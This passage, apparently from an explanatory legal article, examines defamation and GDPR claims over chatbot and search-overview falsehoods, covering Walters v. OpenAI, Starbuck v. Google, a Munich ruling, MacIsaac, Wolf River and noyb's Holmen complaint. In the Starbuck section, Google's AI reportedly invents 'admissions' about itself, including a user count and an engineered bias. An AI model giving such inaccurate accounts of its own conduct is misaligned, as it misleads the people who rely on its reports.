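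Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss the Starbuck case in Delaware. It argued instead that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. This leaves open whether the immunity could ever apply. Companies may still try the defence when a search summary copies a false sentence word for word from a newspaper, because that looks much more like third-party content than a summary that merges two men with the same name.

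### A journalist who did not believe the answer

The first American defamation case over a chatbot's output to reach judgment depended partly on how much the reader already knew. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint from a web link, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI. The complaint had nothing to do with the radio host Mark Walters. But according to Walters's brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) in Georgia, ChatGPT described a lawsuit in which the founder of a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, was suing him for embezzling the group's money.

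ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that the complaint was newer than its training data. Riehl had other information about the lawsuit and soon established that the summary was wrong. He never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several separate grounds. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the first was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and what Riehl already knew. Cason also found that Walters had shown neither fault nor any loss for which OpenAI owed damages.

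The reasoning on fault matters most for later cases. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes Walters as a nationally known public figure, which meant he had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. Judge Cason required more than general knowledge that the system made mistakes, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

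Developers have a reasonable concern about liability, because no company can read every answer before the user does. If every false sentence created liability, offering a general chatbot might be impossible. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court refused to make the developer of a model that hallucinates automatically liable for all its hallucinations. He also reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against hallucination rules out actual malice altogether. That would go much further, because a company that had worked hard on accuracy in general could then ignore a complaint about a specific person.

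### What a warning is worth

OpenAI's warnings helped it in Georgia, but Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly failed in Munich. The Munich court accepted that users could check the links and might know they should, but held that a statement remains defamatory even if further research could refute it. It compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

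The two courts considered different readers. Cason's was a journalist who had received warnings about the document he was asking about. The Munich court's was an average searcher who saw a complete answer beginning with "Yes", with nothing in the text to suggest it might be unreliable. A German court might well have found that Riehl was not misled, and a Georgia court might have been less willing to excuse an answer without such warnings.

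The courts were also deciding different questions. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. The publishers wanted Google to stop publishing a false statement, which a German court can order without finding that anyone was careless. A warning is therefore a better defence against a claim of carelessness than against a request to remove a false statement.

In Delaware, Judge Adams did not rule on whether Google's warnings affected its liability. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the warnings, so Adams could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. The Georgia ruling did not help Google at that stage, because Cason had decided it using evidence gathered after the early motions, including expert testimony about the warnings in that case.

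A general notice at the bottom of a chatbot's window is therefore weak protection. A warning is most persuasive when it tells the reader what is wrong with the particular answer, for example that the system could not open the court document. It would be even safer if the system did not then describe the document.

### A cancelled concert

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could point to someone who had acted on a false answer. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after a Google overview called him a sex offender. He learned of the overview in December 2025, when the First Nation confronted him with it. The First Nation later apologised publicly, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*.

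In his claim, filed in Ontario in February 2026, he said the overview had described him as being on the national sex offender registry and as having convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. He thought the details came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. He sought $1.5 million.

MacIsaac also blamed the overview's "defective design" and said that Google knew, or should have known, that it could return false information, according to The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation* (2026). He is treating the overview like a faulty product, so his argument does not depend on who "said" the words. It would suit cases of mistaken identity, because the mistake lies in how the system combines sources that may each be correct.

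MacIsaac's side ended the case by filing a notice on 29 July 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026), so it will not produce a ruling on either argument. It could have been a useful test because Canadian law, which is closer to English law than to American, presumes falsity and harm once a claimant proves a defamatory publication.

### What the company knew

Proving that a company knew about an error is easier if somebody told it. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, says he complained to Google about its Bard chatbot in public posts from December 2023. He also sent Google written notices, which its legal department received on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came later, between 14 August and 17 October.

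Many of those statements read like the results of court cases. Google's systems allegedly generated claims that Starbuck had been convicted of breaching a restraining order and, in 2001, of assault. The alleged output also included a claim that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says that the systems also made up sources. Google did not argue in its motion that any of the statements were true.

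Google publicly replied that the lawsuit mostly concerned Bard hallucinations it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Google's account fits Starbuck's early complaints but not the dates of the 22 statements.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court considers only whether the claimant could possibly win if his allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that any of them are. The case can go on to discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence.

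Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak. He says Google's AI generated admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck cannot call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its admissions. The objection is strong because a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a conviction. Adams called the bias theory sensational but declined to rule it out before discovery, as Claims Journal (2026) also reports.

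The written notices are more promising for Starbuck. A public figure suing an organisation must eventually prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. No person at Google wrote the sentences, so Starbuck needs to show that somebody responsible for the system learned of them and failed to act. Adams thought the legal department's staff might be among those responsible. But the notices were not in the court's papers, and they would prove much less if they named different falsehoods from the 22.

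This problem may be smaller for a claimant who is not a public figure. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an overview that said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the false claim, and estimates its losses at more than $100 million.

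If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company would normally need to prove negligence, not actual malice. The parties would then argue about whether Google took reasonable care, for example by checking that a source named Wolf River before repeating an accusation against it. Google has said that most overviews are accurate and that it acted quickly once it learned of this error. As of late 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

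### The duty of accuracy in European law

European data protection law can apply even when only the claimant has received the false statement, which would not be enough for defamation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that processes information about a person to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false information without delay. The person can also ask for a correction.

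Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The group asked the authority to order that the false output be deleted and the model adjusted, and to impose a fine.

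OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since made it more accurate. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false information might remain inside the model. However, a model has no record on Holmen that an engineer could correct, and it may have produced the murder claim only as a likely continuation of a story about an unfamiliar name. If so, there is no stored claim to erase, although the model could still generate new false ones.

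OpenAI could argue that it would be unfair to require perfect accuracy from a system that works with probabilities, and that it tells users to check the answers. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of European data protection authorities found such warnings useful for preventing misunderstandings but insufficient to meet the duty of accuracy. That view is closer to the Munich court's than to the Georgia court's, though the task force's report does not bind courts.

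A complaint to a regulator can be cheaper than a lawsuit, but it does not always bring a lasting correction. When the court reporter Martin Bernklau complained, Copilot's accusations returned after three days. Complaints are also available only to individuals. In the German text of its judgment, LG München I (2026) held that the GDPR did not apply because the claimants were companies, so they had to rely on the German law that protects a business's reputation.

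### A newspaper that prints the output

A newspaper that prints a model's false report is in a weaker legal position than most AI companies, because nobody doubts that the newspaper published it. Section 230 will not protect the newspaper from liability for an article it chose to publish as its own, and it can't argue that readers should have checked the report themselves.

The AI company's warnings may weaken the newspaper's defence. A reporter who knows that chatbots invent quotations, and prints a chatbot's quotation without checking it, will struggle to show reasonable care. In the United States, some courts have excused newspapers that reprinted a story from a reputable news agency with no reason to doubt it. A newspaper has less reason to trust a model, because the model usually has no reporter in the courtroom and its maker tells users to verify what it writes.

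A public figure would still have to prove actual malice. Carelessness alone isn't enough, so an editor who honestly believed an invented quotation was real might have a defence. That defence gets weaker if the quotation was wildly improbable or somebody had already questioned it. Adams notes that a refusal to retract can also support an inference of actual malice.

In England, the newspaper might argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A judge would probably want to know what the reporter did to check the story, and a record of calls to the court would be much better evidence than a chatbot transcript. The paper can also limit the damage by promptly correcting the story and offering compensation, but only if it takes the complaint seriously when it arrives.

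A newspaper that lets a chatbot answer readers takes on both kinds of risk, because it chose the system and publishes the answers under its own name, but no editor checks them first. If the chatbot invents a criminal conviction, the newspaper could well be treated as having made the claim itself under the Munich court's reasoning, even though another company built the model. The newspaper's contract with that company may decide who finally pays, but the person falsely described as a criminal can still sue the newspaper.
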